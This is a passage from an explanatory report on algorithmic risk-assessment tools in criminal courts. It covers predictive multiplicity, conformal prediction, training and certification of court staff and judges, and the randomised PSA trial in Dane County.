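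### When equally accurate models disagree

The bootstrap changes the records but keeps the developers' method. The developers could also have chosen different weights that predict just as well. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when equally accurate models give the same person conflicting predictions. Two models that are each wrong about 3 people in 10 might be wrong about the same three and never disagree, or wrong about different people and disagree about six of the ten.

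Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured how often this happens. Using records of 5,380 people from the Broward County data, they found the linear model with the fewest errors, which misclassified 33% of them. For each person, they looked for the most accurate linear model that made the opposite prediction. If its error rate was within one percentage point of the best model's, they counted that person's prediction as ambiguous.

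By this test, 44% of people had an ambiguous prediction. Replacing the best model with a single competitor could change 17% of predictions. Across eight datasets on missed court dates and rearrest, the share of ambiguous predictions ranged from 4% to 53%. The share could also differ by race: for violent rearrest in Broward County, 72.9% of Black defendants had ambiguous predictions, compared with 37.2% of white defendants.

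These figures count yes-or-no predictions, so a move from 49% to 51% counts as a conflict. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) proposes a measure that suits courts better. The viable prediction range shows how much a person's risk estimate varies across competing models. A man whose estimates run from 48% to 52% has a well-supported estimate near the cut-off. If they run from 20% to 70%, his result depends heavily on which model the developers chose.

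Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, looked at typical disagreement instead of the worst case. They fitted 100 logistic regressions to different subsamples of the COMPAS data. All 100 predicted that one person would reoffend, while for another person they split evenly. To score such results, Cooper and colleagues use self-consistency, the chance that two models picked at random agree about a person. If *a* models predict rearrest, *b* predict none, and *n* is the total:

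Self-consistency = 1 − 2ab / (n(n − 1))

When 80 models predict one outcome and 21 predict the other, self-consistency is 0.67. An even split gives about 0.5. Cooper and colleagues then tried random forests, which combine many decision trees, on the same data. About half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning at least 19 of the 101 models differed from the majority. For nearly a quarter, the prediction was effectively a coin toss. Random forests vary more from sample to sample than the weighted sums most courts use, so these numbers probably overstate the problem for existing tools. Self-consistency was almost identical across racial groups, whereas Marx and colleagues found uneven ambiguity for violent rearrest.

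*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found much less disagreement in a study of RisCanvi, which has supported decisions about prisoners in Catalonia since 2009. Singh and Castillo used about 17,500 releases to build possible replacements for the tool, which predicted whether a person would return to prison for a new crime within five years. They collected 78 models of similar quality with quite different weights. Two models picked at random agreed about a person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. Most disagreements concerned people close to the cut-off.

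One likely reason is that Singh and Castillo accepted only models in which progress in rehabilitation can never raise the score and error rates are similar across groups. These conditions leave fewer models whose predictions could differ. Their search was also incomplete. When Marx and colleagues used a looser search of 1,100 ordinary regressions, ambiguity in the Broward data appeared to be 10% instead of 44%. The 91% therefore applies to models that a careful agency might plausibly build. As Singh and Castillo acknowledge, it does not rule out that an equally good model would have favoured a particular prisoner.

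### Conformal prediction with 19 cases

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible outcomes designed to contain the true outcome in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%, whereas bootstrap intervals and prediction ranges describe uncertainty about a probability. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method, which works with any model.

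Suppose a county takes 19 past defendants whose records were not used to build its tool. For each one, staff calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the tool gave to the actual outcome. If the tool gave a woman a 30% chance of rearrest and police did not rearrest her, it gave the actual outcome a 70% chance, so her error score is 0.30. If police did rearrest her, her score is 0.70.

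Staff sort the 19 scores from smallest to largest and take the one in this position, rounded up to a whole number:

Position = (n + 1) × (1 − α)

Here *n* is the number of past cases and *α* is the share of errors the county will tolerate. With 19 cases and 90% coverage, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.70, then for each new defendant the tool keeps every outcome whose error score would be 0.70 or less.

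| Chance of rearrest | Error score for "rearrest" | Error score for "no rearrest" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | "No rearrest" |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 | "Either" |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.75 | "Rearrest" |

If the new defendant comes from the same population as the 19, his error score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are ranked together. The set contains his true outcome if his score is no higher than the threshold, which is true in 18 of the 20 places, or 90%.

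This guarantee is an average over all defendants. The answer "either" is never wrong, so if 60 of 100 people receive it, all ten permitted errors can fall on the other 40, making one in four of their definite answers wrong. Coverage can also differ between groups. For example, coverage of 95% among 800 men and 70% among 200 women averages 90%. Cresswell and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not hold within subgroups, including the people who receive large sets.

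For rare events, coverage is misleading in the same way as plain accuracy. If police arrest 3% of released people for violence, a tool that always predicts "no violent arrest" has 97% coverage.

A court would need many more than the 19 cases used here to show the arithmetic. Of all counties that followed this method with 19 cases, about one in twenty would have true coverage below 77%. With 1,000 cases, about one in twenty would have true coverage below 88%. The method also assumes that new defendants resemble the earlier ones, and a change in policing or release policy breaks that assumption. Because the county knows outcomes only for people whom judges released, the guarantee does not extend to people they would have detained.

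For a yes-or-no event, a prediction set also contains less information than the probability behind it. In the example, everyone between 30% and 70% gets "either", so the method only sorts people into groups using two cut-offs. Defendants at 5% and 29% both get "no rearrest", although a court might reasonably send a reminder only to the second. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use of a prediction set is not well defined. With a calibrated probability, a judge can at least compare the risk with a cut-off that somebody has justified. Courts that already have good probabilities gain little from replacing them with sets.

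### Does showing uncertainty improve decisions?

Conformal sets have helped people in other tasks. Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 450 paid participants, who had to name an object in a photograph shown for a fifth of a second, identify the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classify a name in a sentence. Some worked alone, some saw a model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set, which contained fewer answers when the model's confidence was higher. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that both contained the right answer about equally often.

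On all three tasks, people given conformal sets were more accurate than people given lists of three. On the emotion task, they averaged 59.1%, compared with 55.4% for people given lists. The gains were largest when the set contained a single answer. According to Cresswell and colleagues, earlier evidence for conformal sets was weaker because one team tested simulated experts and another picked the test images by hand. People given conformal sets were not consistently faster.

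The model alone was still more accurate than the people it assisted on two of the three tasks. In the emotion task, its first choice was right 67.2% of the time. In the photograph task, people tended to do worse with the model's help than without it on the kinds of object that the model recognised poorly. The same could happen in court if a tool performed badly for one group of defendants.

The benefit probably would not carry over to predicting rearrest. The participants chose from 10 or 20 possible answers, so a set of two ruled out most of the wrong ones. A prediction of rearrest has only two possible answers, so a set containing both rules out nothing. The participants also saw the right answer after every attempt and could learn when to trust the sets, while a judge may never hear what happened to a defendant.

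Evidence from court staff is less encouraging. In the experiment with 298 judges, lawyers and pretrial officers, participants made the same decisions whether they saw a range or a single figure, but the experiment did not test whether seeing a range improved their forecasts. A state court administration could test this with old files whose outcomes it knows. Half of the participants would see only the tool's probability, and half would also see its interval and the number of similar cases. All would then estimate the probability of rearrest. If the added information helps, people who see a wide interval should move further from the tool's figure when the file gives them reason to, and their forecasts should be more accurate overall.

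### When the tool answers "either"

A tool can also decline to predict when its estimate is too unstable. Cooper and colleagues built a system that trains 101 models and gives a prediction only if self-consistency reaches a chosen level, such as 0.75. With random forests, almost half of the people in the COMPAS data would get no prediction. In an income-prediction dataset, the system would have been wrong about close to 40% of the people it declined to classify, compared with 8% of the rest. But it also declined more often for men than for women, so a court should check who gets no prediction.

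Before a court uses the tool, it needs a written rule for people for whom the tool answers "either". The tool's report should give the reason for "either", because that answer can come from a firm estimate of 50% or from a shortage of similar cases. If the estimate is firm, the report should state it as "about 50 of 100", which both sides can argue over. If the estimate rests on ten past defendants, the report should give that number, and neither side should be able to cite the estimate as a finding.

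A tool should not report "either" as "medium risk", because a judge would read that as a prediction. Moore and colleagues argue that if an output is highly unusual or hard for people to justify, courts should not count it as evidence for or against a defendant. The same rule suits "either", so the judge would decide on the charge, the arguments and the person's circumstances, as in a court without the tool. The Partnership on AI thinks it might be reasonable to use tools to release more people automatically, but never to detain anyone automatically without a timely individual hearing. A county that released everyone with a "no rearrest" answer would therefore have to give everyone with an "either" answer a prompt hearing.

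Singh and Castillo go further and propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the competing models produces. They cite the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. A prisoner cannot know that an equally good model would have rated him lower, so the rule gives him the lower score without his having to appeal.

Singh and Castillo tested the rule on 1,881 people released in 2019. Compared with a typical single model, it reduced the false positive rate from 43% to 28% but raised the share of missed reoffenders from 17% to 31%. That is roughly 200 fewer false alarms and 77 more missed reoffenders. RisCanvi's current model missed 84% of reoffenders in the same group, far more than even this lenient rule. Singh and Castillo attribute part of the rule's success to gaps in their training data, which lacked people from recent years who had stayed out of prison. The trade-off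 could therefore be less favourable elsewhere.

Where the government must already justify detention, treating "either" as no evidence is the simpler rule, because the prosecutor must then make the case with other evidence. The lowest-score rule matters more where a score has automatic consequences. In Louisiana, a prisoner needs a low score to go before the parole board, so counting "either" as no score could prevent him from getting a hearing.

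Lawyers may still use a figure after the assessors have set it aside. Singh and Castillo cite reports from Catalonia that staff lowered high RisCanvi scores and gave their reasons, but prosecutors quoted the original scores to oppose release. A court rule on "either" should cover such uses, and the court should publish how often each group receives that answer. If most defendants receive it, the tool is not helping judges tell them apart, and the court should reconsider using it.

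## Training the people who enter, read and contest scores

A report that gives a range or the result "either" helps only readers who know how to use it. Requirement 6 is training by role, because each role needs different skills. A clerk has to read court records the same way other clerks do, a judge has to interpret a score in a few minutes, and a lawyer has to find out what is wrong with the score before the hearing. Attending a course doesn't prove that someone has these skills, so each group needs its own test.

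| Group | What they must be able to do afterwards | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks and pretrial staff | Turn a court record into the tool's entries using written definitions, and report a gap instead of guessing | They code old files for which a trainer has written an answer key |
| Judges | Say what event the number refers to, how common it is and what the tool leaves out, and give sound reasons for departing from it | They work through short cases, and a colleague marks their reasons |
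| Prosecutors and defence lawyers | Find a wrong or missing entry, recalculate the score and request a correction | They search full case files with planted errors, against a deadline |

### Do two clerks code a file the same way?

Suppose two clerks each read the same 50 files and record whether the person has missed a hearing before.

| | Second clerk: yes | Second clerk: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
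| First clerk: yes | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| First clerk: no | 3 | 28 | 31 |
| Total | 19 | 31 | 50 |

They agree on 44 of 50 files, or 88%. But they would agree on some files even if neither had opened them. If each clerk wrote "yes" on 19 files chosen at random, both would say yes in about 14% of files (0.38 × 0.38) and no in about 38% (0.62 × 0.62), for a total of about 53%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the clerks got beyond chance, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

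κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.880 − 0.529) / (1 − 0.529) ≈ 0.75

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Fifty files give only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about 0.55 to 0.94.

The percentage of files on which clerks agree is most misleading for rare facts. Suppose the clerks also code whether each defendant has a prior violent conviction, and both mark yes in 1 file and no in 43. They again agree on 88% of files, but they agree on only one of the seven in which either clerk marked yes, and kappa is only 0.18.

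Kappa does not show which clerk is right. Two clerks who learned the same mistake from the same supervisor would agree perfectly, so the trainer needs an answer key. The trainer should also read the six disputed files. If four of them concern people who missed court because they were in jail in another county, the clerks need a written rule for that situation more than practice. The PSA's national manual leaves uncommon cases to each jurisdiction, so part of a clerk's training has to be local.

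One disputed entry can matter a good deal. For the 21-year-old in the earlier PSA example, recording the missed hearing raises his missed-court score from 3 to 4 and his new-arrest score from 4 to 5. The pass mark for training should take this into account, because a clerk who gets 95% of entries right would still make at least one mistake in about 37% of assessments, assuming nine factors and independent errors.

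### Scoring reliability after a course

Most research on scoring concerns questionnaires longer than the PSA. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which probation services and prisons use widely, has 54 items on subjects from criminal history to friends and attitudes. In *Assessing the Inter-rater Agreement of the Level of Service Inventory Revised*, Lowenkamp, Holsinger and colleagues had 167 correctional staff in a western state separately score the same written description of an offender at the end of a three-day course.

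At least 90% of the newly trained staff gave the same answer on 43 of the 54 items. Most (86%) put the offender in the "medium/high" category, and the other 24 people chose a different one.

For many of the weakest items, the description seems to have given too little information. The form lets scorers circle an item to mark information as missing. When asked whether the offender had a criminal relative or spouse, 51% answered no, 37% circled the item and 9% answered yes. The answers about punishment for misconduct in custody split similarly. Half of the group apparently treated missing information as a "no". A court clerk faces the same choice when a neighbouring county's records are not on the screen, and an omission of that kind distorted the score in the San Francisco case. A course should therefore include files with gaps and teach clerks how to handle them.

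The 167 results do not show how much the course affected scoring, because nobody scored the description before the course and nobody scored it without taking the course. Lowenkamp and colleagues measured agreement with the most common answer, which may not be the correct one.

*Field reliability of the SAVRY with juvenile probation officers* (2012) covers 408 probation officers and social workers who learned to score the SAVRY, a structured assessment of violence risk in young people. Their total scores and overall risk ratings on four standard cases agreed closely with an expert consensus. Those trained by a colleague with extra preparation did better than those trained by an expert. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result is encouraging for a county that cannot afford outside instructors.

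Staff probably score written cases more consistently than they score real ones at work. In a real LSI-R assessment, staff interview the person and collect the records themselves, and two interviewers may hear different things. Palo Alto University describes the same problem with the PCL-R, a checklist for psychopathy. The PCL-R manual reports a reliability of 0.89 for the total score, but this comes from studies that retrained or replaced unreliable raters. Psychologists in practice may be short of time or records, and the side that hired them has a stake in the result. A court should therefore also have a second person rescore a sample of real assessments from the original sources.

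*An Examination of the Inter-Rater Reliability and Rater Accuracy* (2018) found that trained raters using the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), the successor to the LSI-R, agreed adequately or strongly on most subjects, but their accuracy varied widely. They were less consistent about companions and attitudes that favour crime than about work, education and family, so those less consistent parts of the form need the most attention. The study recommends annual refresher training and clearer guidelines for the subjective items. The inconsistency on these items is also a reason to favour tools like the PSA, which leave less to interpretation.

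Better scoring should lead to better predictions, and some evidence suggests it does. *Predicting Outcome With the Level of Service Inventory-Revisited* (Flores, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2006) examined how the quality of an agency's implementation relates to the tool's predictive validity. Lowenkamp and colleagues cite an earlier manuscript by the same team, which found that the LSI-R predicted significantly better in agencies with formal training and longer experience with the tool. Agencies that train their staff may also keep better records, so training may not explain all of the difference.

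### Certification and renewal

The State of West Virginia's *User and Trainer Certification Policy* requires staff who want to use the LS/CMI to pass two exams at the end of a workshop, one on content and one on rating a case. They need 75% on both. On the rating exam, they must also get no more than six items wrong in the first section, and their total must be within 3 points of the correct one. Anyone who fails may retake the tests once.

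The separate limit on wrong items is sensible. Someone who wrongly adds three risk factors and omits three others will get the right total, but the offender's supervision plan will still address the wrong problems. The 3-point tolerance is harder to defend for a person near a boundary, where one point can change the category. An exam could include one such case and require the right category as well as a close total.

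Federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) to decide whom to supervise closely and which needs to address. The scheme includes certifying officers, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2011) covers in a separate section of its overview of the tool. The U.S. Courts list training and certification alongside continued monitoring and research. Most important for judges, the Administrative Office's *An Overview of the Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment* (2018) cautions that the office had not yet fully studied whether such tools suit decisions other than supervision, including sentencing. A certificate shows that an officer can score the form, but it does not make the score suitable for a decision the tool was not designed to support.

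Maryland law, as Pocket Law reproduces it, requires annual training for parole and probation agents, their supervisors, parole commissioners and hearing officers. The training covers criminal risk factors, effective interventions, and ways to encourage compliance, including the payment of restitution. These subjects all concern how to respond to risk. The required subjects do not include how often a risk assessment is wrong or how a person can challenge one, both of which the Partnership on AI wanted users to learn.

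Private courses also teach scoring. Safer Society's *Training Evaluation* (2025) describes a two-day course on the Static-99R, the sexual-offence scale that Dutch probation services also use. Participants learn why each item is relevant, practise ordinary and difficult cases, and discuss using the tool to assess people from different ethnic groups. For the PSA, it is better to retrain staff when the definitions, the county's data sources or the local release table change than once a year.

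### A syllabus for judges

Few judges will score a form, so they need little of what the courses above teach. Their training can be shorter and consist mostly of exercises. The exercises below use the invented county from earlier sections, but a real course should use the court's own validation figures.

| Topic | Exercise | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| What the score predicts | A defendant has threatened his former partner. Does a low new-arrest score mean that she is safe this week? | No. The score estimates the chance of any new arrest, and the tool has no record of the threat. |
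| Base rates | The violence flag catches 40% of people with a later violent arrest and 10% of everyone else. How often is it right where 6% of released people have such an arrest? | About 20 times in 100 |
| Intervals | Two defendants both have a 60% estimate, one based on 370 similar people and one on ten. Which estimate should new evidence change more? | The one based on ten |
| Known errors | The report says 35%, but the last local validation found that police arrested 25% of people with that prediction. Which figure should the judge use? | About 25%, until someone corrects the tool |
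| Overrides | The judge wants stricter conditions than the tool recommends because of a pending charge. Is that a good reason? | Not by itself, because the score already counts the charge |
| Disputed entries | The defence says that a missed hearing belongs to another person. What should the judge do? | Have the entry checked and ask for the score with and without it |

The first exercise addresses a misunderstanding found in practice. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports on workers at a child welfare agency who used a predictive tool to screen reports of maltreatment. The workers were concerned with a child's immediate safety, while the tool predicted indirect signs of risk over a much longer period. The agency intended the workers' assessments and the tool's predictions to complement each other, but the workers had little or no chance to learn about the tool and were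 unsure how to combine the two. A judge faces the same difficulty when considering a score for "any new arrest" alongside a witness's fear.

Overrides, or decisions that depart from the tool's recommendation, need the most discussion. A judge may override because of a fact the tool lacked, such as a job offer that the employer has confirmed, a fact it already counted, such as the pending charge, or an impression with little predictive value. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly distinguish informative facts that a tool cannot observe from "noise" such as demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. Only a fact the tool lacked is a good reason to change the estimate of risk. A judge may also accept the estimate and still depart from the recommendation, for example because a single parent would lose her home if detained.

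In a courtroom, it is hard to separate information that only the judge has from noise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give expressions of remorse as an example of such information, but the judge sees remorse mainly through demeanour, which they count as noise. They also find little evidence on when overrides improve decisions. An exercise on overrides therefore cannot have a complete answer key. Judges can write down their reasons for the same ten cases and compare them. A reason that one judge uses for release and another for detention deserves a long discussion.

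### What lawyers should practise

A lawyer who has passed the three tests described earlier can recompute a score, spot a mistake and say what correcting it would change. Training also has to recreate the pressure of a real hearing. In a useful exercise, the lawyer gets a report, a court file and 30 minutes. The file shows that a charge ended in diversion before anyone filed it in court. The lawyer has to find the document, ask the named staff member for a correction and tell the judge in two sentences how the scores change. If a correction would not change the score, the lawyer should notice that and decide whether to use the hearing time for another argument.

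Prosecutors should do the same exercise with a file that leaves something out, since the prosecutor in San Francisco missed the omission too.

When a tool relies on a questionnaire, lawyers also need to know how to challenge the recorded answers. The Partnership on AI warns that staff who question an arrested person can manipulate the answers, and cites cases of "criteria tinkering". It considers scrutiny by the opposing side probably the best protection. Lawyers can practise by asking a trainer who plays the assessor who gave an answer, whether anyone checked it against a record, and what the manual's instructions were for when the person refused to reply. For an item on attitudes or companions, where trained raters are least consistent, the lawyer can also ask whether a second assessor scored it.

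### Does training improve decisions?

People can learn what a score means without changing their decisions. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions*, studied how such lessons affect laypeople's reliance on models, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites their work as evidence that AI literacy shapes reliance. But courts want judges to rely on a tool in the right cases, not simply to rely on it more or less.

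Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, asked 480 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones. Some had no training, while the others first took one of five short tutorials with written rules, worked examples or both, based on a model that was right 86% of the time. Trained participants got about 60% right. Every trained group did better than the untrained one, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of the five tutorials, and the group a person was in explained about 3% of the variation in accuracy.

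Participants rated the tutorials more highly than the results justified. About 74% called their tutorial useful, rising to 90% for the most popular version, which was not clearly better than no training. A court that judges its courses by feedback forms could easily keep the wrong one. In a smaller study with 16 students, 7 of the 12 who saw examples mostly memorised words or matched patterns, such as the model's link between "Chicago" and fake reviews, without understanding why the link existed.

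In a second experiment, Lai and colleagues gave another 480 people the most popular tutorial and then offered most of them help during the task. Coloured highlights showing which answer each word supported raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%. Adding the model's prediction did not clearly raise it further. Help during the task thus raised accuracy more than the tutorial had, which is an argument for printing a flag's hit rate on every report instead of expecting judges to remember it from a course.

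Telling people when to trust a tool can also make them less accurate if they aren't trained. MIT News described an automated course that taught people when to trust an AI system on an image task and improved their joint accuracy by about 5%. When the researchers gave people the advice without the training, accuracy fell.

People who know a tool's weaknesses may still follow its wrong recommendations. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), participants did so even though they could usually do the task alone, had information showing that the system's confidence was very low, and had the expertise to understand that information. They did reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones. The scenarios were online and had no real consequences, so people in court could be more or less likely to follow wrong recommendations.

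Professional experience helps only a little when an AI is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with laypeople on decisions about teaching. When the AI suggested the wrong label, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the laypeople 76%. Some of these questions were hard anyway, but people who saw no AI suggestion made significantly fewer mistakes.

Feedback is the most promising part of training. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who learned the correct answers adjusted to how reliable their assistant was. In a second experiment, participants did not learn the answers, and by the final questions the assistant's quality no longer affected how much it swayed them. Two older studies found that people can judge advice without feedback, but participants in those studies may have noticed how often the adviser agreed with them.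 The 2026 experiments removed that clue by fixing the rate of disagreement.

A tool's agreement with a judge is a poor substitute for feedback on its performance. Lu and Yin found in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* that people with little information about a model's performance rely on how often it agrees with them in cases where they feel confident. Judges are in this position because they seldom learn how their decisions turned out. A judge who overestimates the risk of young defendants may therefore come to trust a tool that makes the same error.

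Practice has also changed how people use a tool for predicting harm to children. In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised online experiment in which novices practised screening reports of maltreatment with the tool's help. The novices came to disagree with the tool much as experienced workers do, drawing on the written story of each case, which the tool could not use. Screening these reports is closer to a judge's work than assessing hotel reviews is, but resembling experienced workers does not make the novices right, since experienced workers may share mistakes.

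The gains from training may also fade. Lai and colleagues tested people in the same session as the tutorial, so the small improvement they found is probably the most a court could expect from a similar lesson months later. Kentucky's judges drifted back towards their old habits after a reform built around risk scores, and the effects of a single course are unlikely to last longer. A court can measure the loss by testing the same people on new cases of equal difficulty after one, six and twelve months, and can repeat the training when results fall below the pass mark.

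### Does training promote the tool?

Training may teach people to trust a tool that doesn't deserve their trust. The people who know a tool best are often those who develop or sell it. MHS, the LSI-R's publisher, requires training for users who lack certain qualifications and also provides that training, which it says will improve case management, treatment planning and service delivery. A public body with no commercial motive can also encourage undeserved trust, as in the Dutch podcast that compared probation officers' own judgment to a coin toss.

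Even neutral researchers can accidentally make a model look more accurate than it is. The model had classified all ten examples in Lai and colleagues' tutorials correctly, which was not intended. People therefore learned its patterns without seeing it make a mistake, although it would misclassify one new review in seven.

People can learn to question scores by practising on some that contain planted errors. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) goes further and proposes debugging an AI system as a way to learn when to rely on it. People who spend a morning looking for faults may afterwards reject sound scores too, so the exercise has to reveal both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected scores. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses two suitable measures. "Correct adherence" is the share of correct advice that a person follows, and "corrective override" is the share of wrong advice that the person rejects.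 If a judge reviews 20 scores, 5 of which rest on a planted error, the first measure is the share of the 15 sound scores that the judge accepts, and the second is the share of the 5 faulty scores that the judge rejects.

| Judge | Sound scores accepted | Faulty scores rejected | Overall mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 75% |
| Rejects everything | 0 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 25% |
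| Checks the file | 13 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 85% |

If a quarter of the training files contain errors, a judge who accepts every score without opening a file will be right 75% of the time, and would pass a test with a single pass mark of 75%. A court should therefore set separate minimums for files with errors and files without them. It should also tell participants how common errors are in real assessments, so that they do not expect one in every four files.

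Planted errors train people to check inputs, but not to recognize when a correctly calculated prediction is wrong, because a later arrest does not make a 20% estimate a mistake. Kawakami and colleagues make the related point that in social work and criminal justice, no recorded outcome fully matches what the decision-maker is trying to achieve.

Judges can practice prediction by estimating the chance of arrest in old cases and then learning the outcomes. A common score is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which counts as 1 for an arrest and 0 for none. A judge who says 20% scores 0.04 if there is no arrest and 0.64 if there is one, and a lower average is better. In the invented county, someone who gave everyone the base rate of 16.5% would average 0.138, and the tool, after correction, would average about 0.129. With 40 cases, chance alone could move a judge's average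 by about 0.08. The exercise gives judges feedback they otherwise lack, but 40 cases are far too few to certify anyone as a good forecaster.

A court can test whether its training course promotes the tool by giving participants two equally difficult sets of case files, one before the course and one after, each containing both sound and faulty scores. If participants accept more of the sound scores after the course and reject at least as many of the faulty ones, they have learned to use the tool. If they accept more of both, the course has only made them more trusting, and the court should rewrite it with someone who has no stake in the tool, such as a public defender.

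## What happened when judges were given scores

A training test shows how judges handle practice files, but not whether a tool changes decisions about real defendants. A court can test this by choosing at random which cases come with a score. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that researchers usually treat such randomised trials as the strongest evidence. The paper also stresses that a tool's effects come from how people act on its predictions, which a validation study does not measure.

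Researchers need to track judges' decisions, later arrests and missed hearings, and how often judges override the tool, because any one of these measures can mislead. Judges may change their decisions without improving them. Even with good scores, arrest rates may stay flat because bail does not prevent arrests. Frequent overrides may mean that judges have relevant information the tool does not use, or that they ignore good recommendations.

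### The trial in Dane County

Dane County's justice council became interested in risk assessment partly because of concerns about racial disparities. In 2017 it introduced the PSA and agreed to a trial with Harvard's Access to Justice Lab. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the prosecutor, the defence lawyer and the court official holding the first hearing after an arrest all received the PSA in a random half of cases. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the assignment was essentially random because a court employee numbered the cases in sequence as they arrived.

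The official, whom most published studies call the judge, chose between a signature bond, which requires no payment, and cash bail, which a person must deposit with the court before release. The PSA report included a recommendation from the county's local table.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

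| Judge's decision | PSA recommendation | Share of 943 cases without the PSA | Share of 948 cases with the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Judges departed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when they did not see it and 24% when they did. When the recommendation was cash bail, judges who saw it imposed cash bail in 52% of cases, compared with 43% for those who did not. When it was a signature bond, they imposed cash bail in 11% of cases, compared with 15%. These shifts almost cancelled out, so the overall share of cash bail was about 25% without the PSA and 26% with it. This explains why one account calls the effect on judges' overall decisions negligible, while Griffin and colleagues report modest but statistically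 significant changes.

### Comparing mistakes that nobody can observe

Ben-Michael and colleagues considered two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again, and imposing cash bail on someone who would have had no new arrest on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, because of the selective labels problem, but random assignment makes it possible to measure how much the scores change its frequency.

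Suppose each group contains 1,000 people. Because the groups were formed at random, about the same number in each would not be arrested if everyone got a signature bond. That number is unknown, but it cancels out of the comparison.

| | Without the score | With the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest | 180 | 170 | −10 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 570 | 580 | +10 |
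| Needless cash bail, if 760 people would have had no arrest on a signature bond | 190 | 180 | −10 |
| Needless cash bail, if 800 people would have had none | 230 | 220 | −10 |

Needless cash bail falls by 10 whichever total is right. In general:

Change in mistakes = change in signature bonds followed by an arrest − change in signature bonds without an arrest

In this example the result is −10 − 10 = −20, or two fewer mistakes per 100 people.

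In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake or in the total. The result was the same for men, women, white people and non-white people. The researchers describe their estimates as relatively precise, but a simple comparison of groups this size has a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 percentage points. If the PSA had prevented three mistaken decisions in every 100, the difference could easily have failed to reach statistical significance.

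The method also assumes that the PSA affects a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision. In Dane County the defence lawyer saw the scores too, and a client who learned he had scored 5 out of 6 might have behaved differently. The same judges also handled cases with and without scores. If they learned the county's table from the scored cases and applied it to the others, the trial would understate the PSA's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to reduce the risk of one case affecting another, and they cite earlier evidence consistent with no such effect.

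"Mistake" also has a narrow meaning here. The law required the judge to consider other factors besides the chance of a new arrest, such as a person's ties to the community. A judge could therefore make a defensible decision that counts as a mistake under this method.

### Would following every recommendation have been better?

Judges often departed from the PSA, so the trial can only give a range for what would have happened if they had always followed it. Throughout that range, following every recommendation would have caused more needless cash bail. Judges without the PSA did better than the PSA alone if a needless cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. At lower weights the result is inconclusive, and the PSA alone did not do better at any weight tested. An earlier version of the paper, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024),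 puts the threshold at 0.35 for violent arrests.

This finding counts against the county's table as much as against the scores. The table recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges without the PSA imposed it in 25%. A more lenient table based on the same scores would have recommended cash bail less often.

The researchers also looked for the best rule on when to show judges the PSA. The rule they found would show it only when both six-point scores were fairly high and the violence flag was present. This rule would prevent only about one mistake in every 100 cases.

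### Why outcomes stayed the same

Griffin and colleagues found clear changes in decisions about some defendants. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, 58% got a signature bond without the PSA, compared with 45% with it. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference, rising from 19% to 30%. But 28% of people in the PSA group were arrested again before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. The groups also did not differ significantly in missed hearings, arrests for violent offenses, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

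Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations but call neither certain. One is that bail deterred few people. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If judges move 13 people in 100 from signature bonds to cash bail, and 5% of those 13 are deterred, the change prevents fewer than one arrest per 100 people. Under those conditions, improving the score's wording or accuracy could not have much effect on arrests.

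The other explanation is that the PSA ranked people poorly in Dane County. Missed hearings rose only slightly with the score, but this may understate how well the score predicted them. The comparison included anyone who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended, and people with higher scores were more likely to face cash bail. If they also spent more time in jail, they had fewer chances to miss a hearing.

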